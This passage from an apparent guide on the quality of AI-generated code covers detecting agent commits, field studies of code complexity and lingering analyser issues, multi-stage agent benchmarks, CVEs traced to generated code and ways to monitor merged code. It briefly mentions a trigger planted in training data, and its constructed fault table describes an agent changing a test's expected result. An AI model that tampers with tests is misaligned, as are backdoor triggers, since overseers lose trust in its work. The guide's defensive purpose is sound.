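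Even after a perfect round of 150 runs, the true failure rate could be 2%, and higher on kinds of work that the 30 tasks don't represent. The agent might respond badly to a phrase that none of the tasks contain, as DeepSeek-R1 apparently did. Anyone who planted such a trigger in the training data would have picked one that nobody was likely to test. The provider could also change something the next day. The tasks, like any tests, miss rules that the developers never thought of.

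The version records help when one of these possibilities turns out to be real. If the shop learns in June that its agent was dropping ownership checks for two weeks in April, it can list the functions the agent wrote in that period and check those instead of searching the whole code base.

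## What happens to generated code after it is merged

Code can pass every test, scan and review and still cause problems months later. To find out how often this happens, researchers study public projects, where the full history of the code is available. They first have to work out which code a model wrote.

### How to recognise generated code

A line of code rarely shows who wrote it, so most studies search Git, which stores each commit with its author, date and message. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million projects for four kinds of trace left by AI coding agents.

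| Trace | Example | What a search for it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | OpenHands commits under its own name | Agents that commit under the developer's name |
| Text in the commit message | "Generated by Replit", or a line naming Claude as co-author | Commits from which someone removed the text |
| An addition to the author's name | "(aider)" | Tools that add nothing, which is most of them |
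| A configuration file | `.cursorrules`, `CLAUDE.md` | Which lines the tool wrote, if any |

*Traces described by Khosravani and Mockus*

Searching for only one kind of trace can miss nearly all of an agent's commits. In data up to October 2025, the two researchers found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but a search for its account name alone found only 28,154 of them (3.3%). Comparisons between agents also depend on which trace is counted. Codex had the most pull requests of any agent but hardly any labelled commits, while Claude Code had many labelled commits but few pull requests.

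Code that a developer pastes from a chat window usually has no label or other record showing that a model wrote it. When there is a label, it doesn't show how much a person changed the code before committing it. Field studies therefore describe only the AI-assisted work that can be identified, and researchers can't assume that people wrote all the unlabelled code.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

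*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that added a configuration file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It used difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change in the projects after they adopted Cursor and subtracts the change over the same months in 1,380 similar projects without it. The remainder is Cursor's effect if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is plausible because their trends matched before adoption.

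In the first month, the adopters wrote three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. SonarQube's warnings rose by 30%, and its complexity score, which estimates how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%. Both of these increases lasted.

These figures are totals for a whole project, and bigger projects have more warnings. In a second analysis that held project size constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. So the adopters may have had more warnings mainly because they had more code, though someone still has to deal with the extra warnings.

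He and colleagues also found that growing complexity slows later work. But they estimate that complexity would have to at least triple to cancel the gain in speed, so this can't be the main reason the gain disappeared. A more likely reason is that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and used it less. The configuration file only shows that somebody in the project started using Cursor.

A follow-up on autonomous agents, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), found similar increases of about 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity. Large gains in speed appeared only in projects with no earlier sign of AI tools.

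Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, then split these projects by whether they had committed instructions or settings for AI tools. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose 53% in those without such files and 27% in those with them. This is weak evidence that the files limit complexity. If the two groups are treated as independent, the reported standard errors imply that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Only 3.8% of the projects with files had added one before the month they adopted the agent. The researchers also point out that teams that write such files may be more careful in general or use better models.

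### Which issues stay in the code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines 302,579 commits labelled as the work of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The researchers ran ESLint, Pylint and Semgrep on each changed file as it was before and after the commit. They attributed an issue to a commit only if the issue was new and on a line that the commit had changed. They then checked whether the issue was still present in the latest version of the project.

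About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, and those commits introduced 484,366 in total, an average of more than 17 each. Nearly nine in ten issues were code smells, such as unused variables or error handling that hides every error. Another 6% were correctness issues, mostly references to variables that didn't exist, and 5% were security issues. The most common security issue was possible path traversal, with 8,677 cases.

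The same commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 security issues for each one they removed.

Of the issues the researchers could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version. The rate was 21% for issues less than three months old and 23% for those older than nine months. Most issues seem to either disappear early or stay, although the two age groups come from different commits and perhaps different kinds of project. An issue also counted as gone if someone had deleted or rewritten the file for another reason.

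In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, so the function crashed whenever that line ran. The maintainers took 42 days to fix it. A Claude commit in another project left an unused variable, which is harmless, and someone removed it the next day.

Liu and colleagues had no human-written code for comparison, so their figures don't show that AI code is worse. Two of them inspected a sample of 99 issues and found that about 14% were false alarms. Only 1.7% of the commits introduced a security issue. This fits *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), in which 98.5% of agents' pull requests that drew no discussion left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged.

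### Agents that extend their own code

Real projects mix the work of people and agents. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied agents working alone. They wrote 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages, with 196 stages in total. An agent writes a program for the first stage. At each later stage, it gets new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the hidden tests.

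One of their two quality measures, erosion, captures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Each function f gets a mass:

```
mass(f) = CC(f) × sqrt(lines(f))
```

CC is cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decision points in the function plus one. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 12 and 36 lines, and four functions with a CC of 3 and 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √36 = 72 and the small ones have a mass of 3 × √9 = 9 each, so erosion is 72 / 108, or 67%. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

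Erosion rose between the first and last stage in 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines by writing nearly the same code for each of seven options. Across 15 models, erosion averaged 68% and verbosity 44%, about twice the level in 473 public Python projects.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages passing all tests |
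|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, told only to solve the task | 49% | 32% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, given a list of bad habits to avoid | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, told to plan first | 29% | 25% | 8.2% |
| Average of 473 public projects | 34% | 19% | not tested |

*Results from Orlanski and colleagues*

Quality guidance helped. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than that of the average public project and almost as concise. The list names some kinds of pattern that the verbosity score counts, but this overlap doesn't explain the drop in erosion. The general quality instruction that Kadam tested made maintainability issues worse, so it may matter that this list is specific.

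However, the guidance mostly improved the code's initial quality. Code still got worse from stage to stage at about the same rate, except with GPT-5.4, whose code improved when it had the list. With either prompt, fewer of GPT-5.5's stages passed all their tests, though the table may exaggerate the drop because the unguided result is the model's best run. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, and later ones may do better.

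The comparison with public projects is also a little unfair to the agents, because maintainers of those projects can reorganise code between features and nobody asked the agents to do that. This suggests that teams could give agents separate tidying tasks. For example, if the shop keeps extending its invoice function to handle receipts, credit notes and accountants, somebody should split it up before the ownership check becomes hard to find among the branches.

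### A comparison that favours the model

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The study compared GPT-4o's solutions to short Python problems with human solutions from programming websites. SonarQube found fewer bugs in the model's code and estimated that those bugs would take less effort to fix. On the hardest problems, though, the model sometimes introduced serious structural faults that the human solutions didn't have.

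This result is consistent with the field studies. People who solve contest problems write for speed and never expect to maintain their code, so it is a low standard for maintainability. In one of the three set-ups, the prompt also included human solutions to the same problem. The experiment shows that a model can write a tidy short program, but most of the problems in the other studies build up as a project grows.

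### Vulnerabilities traced to generated code

Analyser warnings only point to possible problems. Stronger evidence comes from CVEs, public records that each describe a vulnerability in a particular product. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for CVEs whose vulnerabilities came from generated code. It starts from the commit that fixed a vulnerability and traces the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them. If that earlier commit has an AI label, the project uses a language model to assess whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

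By 24 March 2026, the project had linked 78 CVEs to AI tools, 43 of them rated high or critical. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly number rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

Both faults in the invoice function are similar to faults on the list. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, put untrusted media file names directly into file paths, which allowed path traversal. It also let people pass an access check by changing their display name to match an approved user's ID.

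The rise is hard to interpret because more developers were using agents, and OpenClaw alone accounts for five of the ten newest entries on the tracker's front page. The total is certainly too low. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories scanned had a fix to trace. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register that OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories but only about 20 could be confirmed as AI-related, because most traces of AI had been removed. Zhao also warned against using the count to calculate AI's share of vulnerabilities, since the rest may come from AI too.

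Outages are harder to study, because companies rarely publish the change that caused one. The only figure here is Sonar's, about its own customers.

### Missing checks or weak ones

None of these studies recorded whether a project tested, scanned or reviewed its changes. A bad result could therefore mean that the checks missed the problem or that nobody ran them.

Developers probably merged the issues that Liu and colleagues counted because they either didn't scan the code or saw the alerts and accepted them. Three free analysers found all of these issues, so a scan with the same rules could have reported them before the merge. The study can't show how many faults get past a team that does scan, because it includes only faults that scanners find. The CVEs are better evidence of such faults, but the tracker doesn't list which checks each project used.

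Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite research by DORA, Google's programme on software delivery, which found that practices such as continuous integration and monitoring predicted stable delivery better than the choice of tools did. The cited publications date from 2018 and 2024, before coding agents were common. Such practices probably still matter, but nobody has yet compared similar projects that use agents, some with particular checks and some without.

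### Monitoring merged code

A team can collect this evidence about its own code. The simplest step is to rescan the whole project whenever the analyser or its rules change. CI often scans only the changed files, using the rules in place at the time, so a function merged in April may never be checked against a rule added in June for unsafe uses of `send_file`. The team should count alerts in old code separately so that an analyser update is not mistaken for a sudden drop in quality.

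When a team finds a fault, it can trace the origin much as the Georgia Tech researchers do. `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line. For the path traversal, a developer would run it on the line with `send_file` to find the commit, and could then use that commit's version record to find other code from the same source.

This works less well for the missing ownership check. The repair adds lines without replacing a faulty one, so there is no earlier line to trace, and the developer has to find the commit that created the function instead. Tracing also depends on labels, so the shop should have its tools add them automatically. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) instead searched public projects for commit messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot", but found only 914 candidates to inspect across 17 AI tools.

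For each fault found after merging, the team should also note why the checks let it through.

| Fault found later | Why it got through | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can open each other's receipts | No test covered it | Add a test with two customers |
| Path traversal in an old export function | The analyser had no rule for it | Add the rule and rescan everything |
| A rarely used page crashes on an undefined variable | Pylint reported it and nobody read the alert | Make this rule block merging |
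| Refunds show the wrong total | The agent had changed the expected result in the test | Require a person to approve test changes |

*Constructed example*

With enough entries, the team can calculate an escape rate for each check, counting only faults of a kind that the check should catch:

```
escape rate = found after merging / (caught by the check + found after merging)
```

If the scanner caught 18 injection faults in a year and two more surfaced later, its escape rate is 2 / 20, or 10%. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so a small team will learn more from the reasons in the table than from the rate. The calculation leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, so the true rate is probably higher. A team that starts looking harder for faults will probably see its escape rate rise at first, even if its checks are as good as before.
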